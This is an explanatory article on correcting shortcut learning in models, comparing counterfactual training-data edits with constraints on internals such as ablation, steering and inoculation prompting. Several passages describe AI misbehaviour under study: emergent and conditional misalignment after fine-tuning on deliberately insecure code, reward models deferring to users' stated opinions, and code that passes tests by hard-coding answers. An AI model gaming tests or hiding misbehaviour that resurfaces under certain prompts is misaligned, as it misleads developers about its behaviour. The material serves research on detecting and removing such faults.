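# Correcting a Model's Reasoning: Edited Training Data versus Constraints on Internals

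## What does it mean to remove an unwanted strategy from a model?

Developers train a machine-learning model on example inputs paired with the answers they want, adjusting the model until its answers match. Training compares only the answers, so the model can learn to reach them in a way nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which helped give this problem its usual name, mentions image classifiers that detect grass instead of cows, and a metal token instead of pneumonia.

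An unwanted strategy is a way of reaching answers that scores well in training but that developers do not want the model to use. The grass and the token are cues, which are features of the input that accompany the right answer in training but are not a good reason for it.

Language models pick up cues too, often from the curated data of their later training stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several of them in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public. In about 250 of the training examples, a user asks when a famous person invented something they did not invent, and the supplied answer rejects the premise. The form of the question became a cue for denial, so Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that confirm true inventions,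 the models rejected true facts less often.

That repair edits the training data. Other repairs act on the model's internals, meaning what the network computes between question and answer. To compare the two kinds, we need to agree on what a repair should achieve, and a good test score is too weak a standard.

### Why correct answers leave the strategy open

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label, averaged over the examples. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident wrong one adds a lot. Two strategies that give the same answers on every training example have the same loss.

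In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. They deliberately used training data that fitted two rules perfectly. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and under the other, it is valid if its parentheses nest properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal counts but faulty nesting, where the two rules disagree, and found that some models had learned to count and others to check nesting. The number of layers, the random seed and the strength of weight decay (a standard pressure towards small weights) all influenced which rule a model learned.

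Larger models vary in the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary development set, but between 0% and 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor"). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named the general condition underspecification. The training task does not fully determine the model, so arbitrary choices that leave the ordinary test score unchanged can still change behaviour in a new setting.

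### A worked example

In these experiments, the intended strategy and the unwanted one perform about equally well. Often the unwanted one performs better, and a small calculation shows why.

Let the label be +1 or −1, equally often. The input has two parts, each also +1 or −1. A reliable feature *r* matches the label 80% of the time, in training and everywhere else. A cue *c* matches it 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time in use. Given the label, *r* and *c* are independent. The cue's figures are realistic by the standards of the field. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, an image benchmark whose two cues match the label 95% of the time in training and 50% in testing.

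The model computes a score, *w*ᵣ*r* + *w*꜀*c*, and answers with its sign. Because the features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule says that each should contribute its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right over how often it is wrong:

- reliable feature: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
- cue: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves the general form of this result, for one core feature and any number of cues. No other weights give a lower training loss. Because the cue's weight (2.94) exceeds the reliable feature's (1.39), the answer always has the sign of the cue. The reliable feature changes only the model's confidence, which is 98.7% when the feature and cue agree and 82.6% when they differ.

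| Reliable feature | Cue | Share of cases in training | Share of cases in use | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | 40% | right |
| right | wrong | 4% | 40% | wrong |
| wrong | right | 19% | 10% | right |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | 10% | wrong |

The model therefore scores 95% in training (76 + 19) and 50% in use (40 + 10). A model without access to the cue scores 80% in both. Removing the cue lowers training accuracy by 15 points and raises accuracy in use by 30 points.

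The training loss does not reveal this. It is 0.16 with the cue and 0.50 without it. In use, the model with the cue has a loss of 1.16, worse than the 0.69 of a model that always puts 50% on each label, because its wrong predictions are so confident. Training also favors the cue from the start. Each step uses the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If both weights start at zero, the first step raises the cue's weight one and a half times as fast as the reliable feature's (0.45 against 0.30 per unit of step size).

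A procedure cannot identify the unwanted cue from the data without further information. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features that match a label 75% and 85% of the time. The data could be an equal mix of two sources in which the first feature is stable at 75%, while the second matches 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. It could also be an equal mix in which the second feature is stable at 85%, while the first matches 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Both mixes produce exactly the same data. The paper proves that such an alternative explanation exists quite generally. In a test on images of coloured digits, a method that inferred the sources from the data scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true division into sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

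Generic penalties on large weights don't remove this difficulty either, so in the worked example somebody still has to know that *c* is the cue. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows for linear models that a penalty on squared weights shrinks the cue's influence but can also shrink that of useful features. A penalty on absolute weights may put all the weight on the cue if the cue and a useful feature are perfectly correlated.

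### Where a correction can act

A language model has the same parts as the toy model, but billions of weights instead of two. Its activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. In a transformer, these are mainly the residual stream, a long list of numbers *h* for each piece of text, which every layer reads and adds to. In the toy model, *r* and *c* correspond to the activations, and 1.39 and 2.94 are the weights applied to them.

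Many concepts appear to correspond to a direction *v* in the space of activations, called a concept direction. If *v* has length one, *v*·*h* measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation *h*. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from *h*. Concept ablation removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. Steering adds a fixed multiple of *v*, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*.

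Reading a concept from a model's activations does not show that its answers depend on that concept. In the parentheses experiment, certain attention patterns (records of which symbols the network draws on) predicted which rule a model would follow on new strings. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues disabled some of the components with these patterns and found that they had been working against the rule.

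Most corrections of language models happen during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. To save memory, researchers often freeze the original weights and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Where the frozen model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the adapted model computes *Wx* + *BAx*, using two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. For a *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021) reported a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable weights for GPT-3. *B* usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, so the adapter has no effect at first. When training ends, developers can merge the product *BA* into *W*.

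The problem in the worked example also arises in fine-tuning, in a different form. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) model each example's gradient as the sum of a part that teaches the task and a part that teaches a trait accompanying it. One well-known dataset consists of insecure code that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would. Every example shows both the coding task and the malicious persona, so the update that teaches the task also teaches the persona. Models fine-tuned on this dataset can then misbehave far outside programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

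### Four kinds of correction

Each family of methods intervenes at a different point in the worked example. The first changes the examples, for instance by replacing the cue in every training input with a coin flip, so that its log-odds weight falls to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The second leaves the examples alone and penalises the attribution, the score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It adds to the loss a term such as λ*w*꜀², which grows with the cue's influence. The third constrains the representation by removing the cue from the activations that later layers read. Concept ablation fine-tuning does this by projecting out the unwanted directions while the model trains. The fourth shifts the activations by adding a fixed vector to them, either when the model is in use, to weaken a trait, or only in training, as in preventative steering. There, the vector supplies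 the unwanted trait, so training pushes the weights less towards producing it.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes both concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering as training-time interventions that developers switch off at deployment. Steering fits the toy model least well because a fixed vector moves the reading of *c* by the same amount on every input. It therefore suits a trait that is simply too strong, but it cannot cancel a cue whose direction varies between inputs.

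The families also differ in how much they remove. Setting *w*꜀ to zero and making *c* unreadable give the same score on this task, but making *c* unreadable also prevents other tasks from using it. For example, a classifier that should not identify cows by grass may still need to recognise a meadow. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a correction should remove the correlation that fine-tuning introduced but keep the concept, since the original model may rely on it for legitimate tasks.

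### Gone, suppressed or replaced

If a corrected model does well on a test where the cue matches the right answer only by chance, the strategy may be gone, as the developers hope. In that case, the cue has no weight in any prompt, and the model scores 80% everywhere. Two other situations can also produce a reassuring result.

The strategy may be suppressed under the test's prompts but return under others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In the worked example,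 if one prompt in ten brought the cue back, accuracy in use would average 77% instead of 80%, a drop that is easy to miss. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests that comparing activations can help find prompts that bring a strategy back.

One way to picture suppression is to treat the model as a weighted mixture of policies, π = Σ *w*ᵢπᵢ, in which training changes the weights *w*ᵢ but not the policies πᵢ. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model of this type. It answered about half the time as "Alice", who solves questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A alone made the model answer as Alice almost always. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63% and accuracy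 on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions under both labels were the same, so the model had stopped answering questions under label B that it could still answer under label A. The set-up is artificial, but the parentheses experiment contains a similar, less contrived case. Some one-layer models judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished model overrides it only on familiar input.

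Another bad strategy may also have replaced the one removed. If the worked example includes a second cue that matches the label 90% of the time in training (log-odds 2.20) and 50% in use, any two features that agree override the third, and the model scores 65% in use. Deleting the first cue lowers this to 50%, because the second cue then always overrides the reliable feature (log-odds 1.39). Yet this model would score 90% on a test that randomises the first cue and leaves the second at its training strength, ten points more than a model that had learned the reliable feature.

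Li, Evtimov and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where methods designed to reduce reliance on one cue increased reliance on others. Alavi derives that removing a cue turns a right answer wrong exactly when that cue had outweighed another, misleading one. In his bird photographs, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures whose watermark pointed to the wrong label. But accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, so the correction was still worth making.

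Better tests can tell some of these cases apart. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, pairs each instruction with the visual cue that belonged to a different task in training. It then counts separately how often the robot completes the instructed task and how often it attempts the task that the cue suggests. A robot that does neither has a different fault from one that follows the cue. This test works only for cues that the testers have thought of.

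### Three questions for any method

A method that sets the weight of *c* to zero on one dataset may not stop the model from using the same cue in a different task, a different wording or a longer conversation. Tests can distinguish suppression from removal only if they include unfamiliar prompts.

Further training can undo a correction. In the worked example, the training loss is 0.50 without the cue and 0.16 with it, and this gap remains even after a successful correction. If developers keep training with the original data and loss function, every gradient step pushes the model toward restoring the cue's weight or recovering the same information through a part of the network that the correction does not cover.

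Lin and colleagues argue that the data alone do not identify the cue, so people must supply some further information. Methods differ greatly in what kind of information they need and how much work it takes to provide. One method may need a person to mark the irrelevant words in thousands of examples. Another may need a set of edited examples with trustworthy labels, and another a few contrasting texts from which to compute a concept direction. Another may need only a single sentence naming the unwanted behaviour, but somebody must already have noticed the behaviour to write it.

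## What do counterfactual training examples teach a model?

A counterfactual example is a training example that someone has edited in one respect to show a model what should matter. A cue edit changes the cue and keeps the label. For example, a cow on grass becomes a cow on sand, and the label is still "cow". A label-flipping edit changes only the deciding content, and only as much as needed to make another label correct. For example, "a wonderful horror film", labelled positive, becomes "a dreadful horror film", labelled negative. Training on the originals together with their edited copies is called counterfactual data augmentation.

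### The edits in the worked example

In the worked example, the cue *c* outweighs the reliable feature *r*, so the model always follows the cue. Adding a counterfactual copy of each training case, with the cue reversed and the label unchanged, makes the cue match the label in half of the enlarged dataset. The cue's weight then falls to zero. The reliable feature keeps its weight of 1.39, and accuracy in use rises from 50% to 80%.

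A label-flipping edit also produces the same weights. The editor turns a case (*r*, *c*, label) into (−*r*, *c*, −label), without needing to know that *c* is a cue. The reliable feature *r* changes with the label, so the two still match 80% of the time. The cue does not change, so it matches the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, which is 50% overall.

The two edits differ in how they affect features that nobody edits. Suppose the inputs contain a second copy of the cue, *c*′, which always equals *c* in the original data. A cue edit that reverses only *c* leaves *c*′ matching the label 95% of the time. The model then gives *c*′ the full weight of 2.94, and its prediction matches *c*′ on every input. If *c*′ is as uninformative as *c* when the model is deployed, accuracy drops back to 50%.

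Label-flipping edits remove the link between the label and both copies of the cue, because both copies stay the same when the label changes. For the same reason, they do this to every good feature that the editor leaves unchanged.

| Feature | Weight without edits | Weight after cue edits to *c* | Weight after label-flipping edits to *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliable feature *r* | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
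| another reliable feature, never edited | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| cue *c* | 2.94, shared with *c*′ | 0 | 0 |
| second copy *c*′, never edited | 2.94, shared with *c* | 2.94 | 0 |

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed paying people to edit examples so that their labels flip. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

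The first task was to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers sampled 2,500 reviews and asked two workers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One edit changed "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and 3 stars to 8. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review. This left 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training and 488 for testing.

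The second task was natural-language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The originals came from SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. For each original, workers rewrote the hypothesis alone and the premise alone to fit each of the other two labels, producing four variants. Other workers checked the labels. The training set included 6,664 revised pairs. In pilot studies a revision took four or five minutes, and the whole collection cost $10,778.

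On film reviews, a linear classifier that used only word frequencies did no better than chance once workers had reversed the opinions:

| Training reviews | Linear: originals | Linear: revised | BERT: originals | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
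| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to change the genre when they reversed an opinion, so in the combined data these words appeared equally often with both labels and lost their influence. The last two rows show results for equal amounts of training data. Replacing half of the originals with edits lowered the linear classifier's score by 1.4 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 33 points on revised ones.

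The revised test set somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the training edits, with the same habits. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. The researchers tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, and training on the edited data beat training on an equal amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter.

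On sentence pairs, BERT trained on 8,300 original examples scored 77.8% on the ordinary test and 44.6% on a version in which workers had rewritten the premises. When trained on the same number of examples, most of them edited, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. The edits also weakened a known shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis without reading the premise. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on original examples and 44.0% after training on the mixture of original and edited ones, because the same hypothesis now appeared with several different labels.

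### Why such edits can help

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation based on measurement noise. In their model, a hidden common cause influences two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the label. If *x*₁ is recorded exactly, linear regression gives *x*₂ no weight. If *x*₁ is recorded with noise, *x*₂ gets some weight because it helps estimate the true value of *x*₁. When every coefficient and variance in their formulas except the noise variance is set to 1, the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0 without noise. They change to 0.6 and 0.2 with noise of variance 1 on *x*₁, and approach 0 and 0.5 as the noise grows without limit.

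The researchers argue that a network trained on limited data represents a review imperfectly, which has an effect similar to literal measurement noise. An editor who rewrites the deciding words sets *x*₁ by hand, so it no longer depends on the common cause. After that, *x*₂ carries no information about the label, however noisy *x*₁ is. The researchers reach the same conclusion for a version in which the label causes the features, as in the worked example. In that version, before editing, the model relies on *x*₂ even without noise.

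The researchers call the analysis speculative, but they tested a prediction that follows from it. Replacing the deciding words with random ones should make a model rely more on cues in the remaining words and hurt it most on unfamiliar text, while replacing the other words should do the reverse. A linear classifier trained on film reviews scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. When the researchers replaced the words in its training data that people had identified as decisive, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp. When they replaced the remaining words, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp.

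The pattern was weaker on sentence pairs. Scrambling the decisive words lowered BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 21 to 32 points, but scrambling the other words also lowered it, by 2.3 to 5.5 points. So the effects were in the predicted order on both tasks, but the predicted improvement from scrambling the other words appeared only for reviews.

### When narrow edits backfire

The 2019 experiments on sentence pairs had not tested models on text from other sources. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text. They compared models trained on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested each model on MNLI, a dataset for the same task that draws its premises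 from ten varied sources.

Models trained on the edited data did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than models trained on a set of ordinary pairs as large as the edited one. They did worse than both on a set of trick questions that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning.

Part of the reason may be that an edited copy repeats most of its original. The edited set contained only 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that if writing an edit takes as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious value in collecting edits as training data, though they still recommend them for testing.

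Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the disappointing results to the good features in the table above that editors left unchanged. In one of their examples, the premise describes two children eating pizza. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction, the label changes but the number of children stays the same. A model trained only on such edits learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number, so it fails when "two" is changed to "three".

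Extending the worked example to three reliable features shows when this does more harm than good. Each feature is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a model that uses all three and ignores the cue scores 89.6%. If editors reverse only the first feature, the other two lose their weight and the model scores 80%. This is still an improvement with the original cue, which is right 95% of the time in training, because the unedited model would score 75% in use. But if the cue is right only 75% of the time in training, it never outweighs a majority of the reliable features. The unedited model then already scores 89.6%, and the edits lower its score by almost ten percentage points.

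Joshi and He prove a similar result for continuous features. When the reliable features and the cues are equally strong overall, incomplete edits leave a model further from the ideal one than no edits would, unless the edited features carry at least about 77% of the reliable signal, measured by squared strength.

To test this on real text, the researchers sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 originals and their 700 edited copies. A model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions. It scored 67.8% on edits that swapped single words and 55.0% on edits involving negation, while a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 75.2% and 69.3%. Training on the broadest type, which replaced whole phrases, transferred much better and beat the ordinary data on three of the five other types. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the researchers mixed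 in more types while holding the total at 1,400 examples.

Edits can also create a cue. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On the "false is not true" questions, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, while those trained on ordinary data scored 57.5%. This probably explains the drop that Huang and colleagues had found.

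The benefit also depended on how much the model already knew. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% when trained on edited pairs and 59.7% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored only 70.0% with edited pairs, down from 73.8%. In a separate comparison of dataset sizes, the edits helped only below about 2,000 examples. A better-trained model can already learn many good features from ordinary examples, so edits that cover only a few of them can hurt it more. That may be why the 2019 results on reviews, which came from small datasets and older models, looked so much better.

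### Automatic edits

If the problem is too few kinds of edit, programs could generate more with little human effort. In early tests by Kaushik and colleagues, however, existing programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones produced much worse training data than people did. BERT scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews when trained with the human edits than with the programs' edits.

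Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, closed most of this gap with a procedure that needs only the original labelled dataset:

1. Train a classifier on the original data, and use its gradients to find the words that most affect its answer.
2. Blank out those words, and have the language model T5 fill the gaps to suit a different label.
3. Keep the new text only if the classifier gives it the intended label.

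T5 tends to put the original words back whatever label it receives, so the researchers added a penalty during training for assigning high probability to the original words under a wrong label. With the penalty, the label really changed in 69% of texts before filtering, up from 42%.

The experiment started from 20,000 SNLI pairs and measured average accuracy over six tests, some from other sources and some built to expose shortcuts. BERT scored 60.4% with no edits, 65.4% with human edits and 68.4% with automatic edits. For the largest RoBERTa model, the corresponding figures were 75.1%, 78.1% and 78.3%. The comparison favours the automatic method because it attempted an edit for each of the 20,000 pairs, while the human edits covered fewer than 2,000, though being able to edit every pair is also the practical advantage of automation.

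The weak point is the classifier in the first step, because it learned from the same data as the model that needs correcting. In the worked example, its gradients would point to the cue, so the program would reverse *c*, flip the label and leave *r* alone, which is the wrong edit. Wen and colleagues try to limit such errors by editing only examples that the classifier gets right. Here, those are the examples where the cue matches the label, so the safeguard makes the problem worse. In the enlarged dataset, the cue would match the label 97% of the time, and the reliable feature would match it 51% of the time. The third step would not catch the mistake, since the classifier scores the new text by the same cue. The gains on SNLI suggest that the gradients usually identified real content there, though the chosen words overlapped only moderately with those people had marked (an F1 score of 0.46,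 where 1 is perfect agreement).

Automatic edits can also get the label wrong. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a film "interesting" and "important". Replacing only the first word with "boring" produces a contradictory review that is not clearly negative. The paper's program searches for groups of up to three words that change the classifier's prediction the most when replaced together. This method too depends on a classifier trained on the original data.

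### Edited images

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) avoids the label problem for images by weakening the evidence in a picture and keeping its label. The program divides a picture of a goose into regions, picks a rival class such as coot, and searches for the regions whose removal shifts the prediction most from goose to coot. It replaces those regions with a blurred and averaged filling and checks that the model still predicts "goose" but with less confidence. It then adds the edited picture to the training data, labeled "goose", so that the model has to learn from the evidence that remains.

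This raised the accuracy of CLIP, an image model, on 100 object classes from 89.5% to 92.7% for ordinary photographs and from 60.9% to 68.0% for paintings, cartoons and other renditions. On all 1,000 classes, a different network gained 1.6 points on renditions and nothing on ordinary photographs. Training took about 1.5 times as long. The results also depended on the attribution method. On ordinary photographs from the 100 classes, selecting regions with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method, raised accuracy only to 90.0%, and a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM gave 89.1%, slightly below normal training.

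This method needs no human to name a cue, but it also has no way of knowing which evidence is legitimate. If a classifier identifies cows by grass, blurring the grass pushes it towards the cow. If it identifies them by the head, blurring the head may push it towards the grass. The tests show that relying on more kinds of evidence helps with unfamiliar styles of picture. They do not show that the method removes a particular unwanted strategy. (Developers can also penalise the attributions directly in the loss, without making new images.)

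Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, targeted a known cue: the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Their classifiers had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected training images to create ten strengths of correlation between view and effusion. At the strongest, 81% of the images in one view showed effusion, compared with 0.6% in the other. They also trained an image generator, RadCF, to redraw a patient's X-ray in the opposite view.

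Redrawing the test images showed that the classifiers relied on the view, which ordinary scores had not revealed. As the correlation grew, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%. On real images, the classifiers' AUC, the chance of ranking a random case with effusion above a random case without it, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

In a second experiment, the researchers added redrawn images to the training data. When view and disease were most strongly correlated, 11.5% of the resulting classifier's predictions changed with the view, compared with 59.3% for an untreated classifier. Neither duplicating the rare combinations of view and disease nor ordinary cropping and rotation kept the figure this low at every correlation strength.

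The method requires labels for the cue and a generator that can change the cue alone, which is hard to do. When RadCF changed the view in a separate check, another classifier found the effusion status unchanged in only 73% of images, although some of the discrepancy will be that classifier's own error. If an edit adds or removes the disease but keeps the old label, the model trains on a wrong label. RadCF also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the view and the image, which Xing and colleagues say is probably untrue of real data.

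### Averaging over edits at test time

Developers can also leave the model as it is and edit the question. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, produce one version of each input for every possible value *s* of the cue, ask the model about each version, and take a weighted average of its answers:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *M*(*x*ₛ)

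Here *x*ₛ is the input with the cue set to *s*, *M* is the probability the model gives to the positive label, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1.

Suppose the reliable feature in the worked example points to the positive label. The uncorrected model gives that label a probability of 98.7% if the cue agrees and 17.4% if it does not. The plain average is 58%, so the answer follows the reliable feature regardless of the cue, and accuracy in use is 80%. However, a confidence of 58% is too low, because the feature is right 80% of the time. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights ranks inputs as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue, but usually gives inaccurate probabilities.

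Weighting each version by how often its cue value accompanied the same content in training corrects the probabilities. In the example these weights are 77% and 23%, and 0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% gives 80%. Users rarely have the training data, so the researchers estimate the weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each version of the text. They use three checks, none of which needs labelled data, to decide whether to trust these estimates or use equal weights instead.

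They tested six open language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model graded solutions to math problems, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was gender. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which the cue strongly predicted the label, then reversed the correlation for testing. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance and lower values mean the cue systematically misleads the model.

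| Task | Fine-tuning | Uncorrected | Averaged over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grading | on inputs and answers | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| grading | on answers only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| occupation | on inputs and answers | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| occupation | on answers only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| grading | none | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| occupation | none | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

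Nobody had trained the models in the fifth row on the artificial correlation, but they still followed the user's opinion so closely that their grades were far worse than chance when that opinion was usually wrong. Averaging brought them only to 0.609, which suggests that grading the solutions was hard for them even without the distraction.

A reward model also grades a language model's answers during training, so a reward model that defers to stated opinions could train the language model to do the same. But the models in this experiment answered with a single letter, so the results do not show whether averaging would work for long written reasoning, which has no single probability to average.

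The method needs a known cue with a short list of values, and an editor that changes only that cue. A simple rule could swap the opinion sentences, but editing the biographies required another language model, Claude Opus. Each question also takes several calls to the model being corrected. Because the method never changes the weights, the unwanted strategy returns whenever someone uses the model without the averaging step. Removing the strategy would take further training, for example on paired prompts with and without the cue.

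## Can changing the prompt around a bad example change what the model learns from it?

Counterfactual editing changes an example's input or its label. This does not help when the fault lies in the response that the model learns to produce. For example, a set of programming solutions may be good Python but pass their tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Rewriting thousands of such responses is expensive, and deleting them also removes the Python. Inoculation prompting keeps the responses and changes the instructions:

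1. Take training examples whose responses show a desired and an undesired trait together.
2. Add an instruction that asks for the undesired trait. For the programming solutions, it could ask for code that passes the given test and fails on every other input.
3. Fine-tune the model on the unchanged responses.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

### Two explanations of the effect

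Suppose that, before fine-tuning, a model shows the undesired trait in 1% of its responses to ordinary prompts and in 90% when a prompt asks for it. The trait then adds 4.61 (−ln 0.01) to the loss under an ordinary prompt, but only 0.11 (−ln 0.90) under the request. Training has little left to gain from the trait, so it puts little pressure on the weights. (Preventative steering applies the same idea to the activations.)

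*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as the score log π₀(*y* | *x*, *C*ₛ) − log π₀(*y* | *x*, *C*₀), where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, *y* is its response to the input *x*, *C*ₛ is the context with the request and *C*₀ is the neutral context. The score in the example is 4.5. A higher score means that the prompt already accounts for more of the behaviour, so the weights have to account for less of it.

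The rival explanation is that the model does learn the trait but ties it to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. The added instruction appears in every training example, so it can become a cue for the trait. Any fixed text could become such a cue, whatever it says, and removing it could weaken the desired trait too.

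A small calculation combines both explanations. Let the log-odds of a trait be *b* + *k* when the training prompt is present and *b* when it is absent. Both traits start at 1% under ordinary prompts, which makes *b* −4.6. For an irrelevant prompt *k* starts at zero, but a request for the undesired trait starts that trait's *k* at 6.8, which gives the 90% above. Each gradient step changes *b* and *k* by the same amount, because both contribute to every training example. Half of what the model learns therefore disappears with the prompt. If training continues until both traits appear in 99% of responses, removing the prompt gives these results:

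| Text added in training | Undesired trait afterwards | Desired trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 99% |
| one irrelevant sentence | 50% | 50% |
| one request for the undesired trait | 3% | 50% |
| the same request in thousands of wordings | 10% | 99% |

In the last row, each wording has its own *k* but appears too rarely to change it much, so nearly all the learning goes into *b*. In every row, restoring the training prompt brings both traits back to 99%. Real networks may not divide the learning so evenly, but experiments have found versions of all these effects.

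### The first experiments

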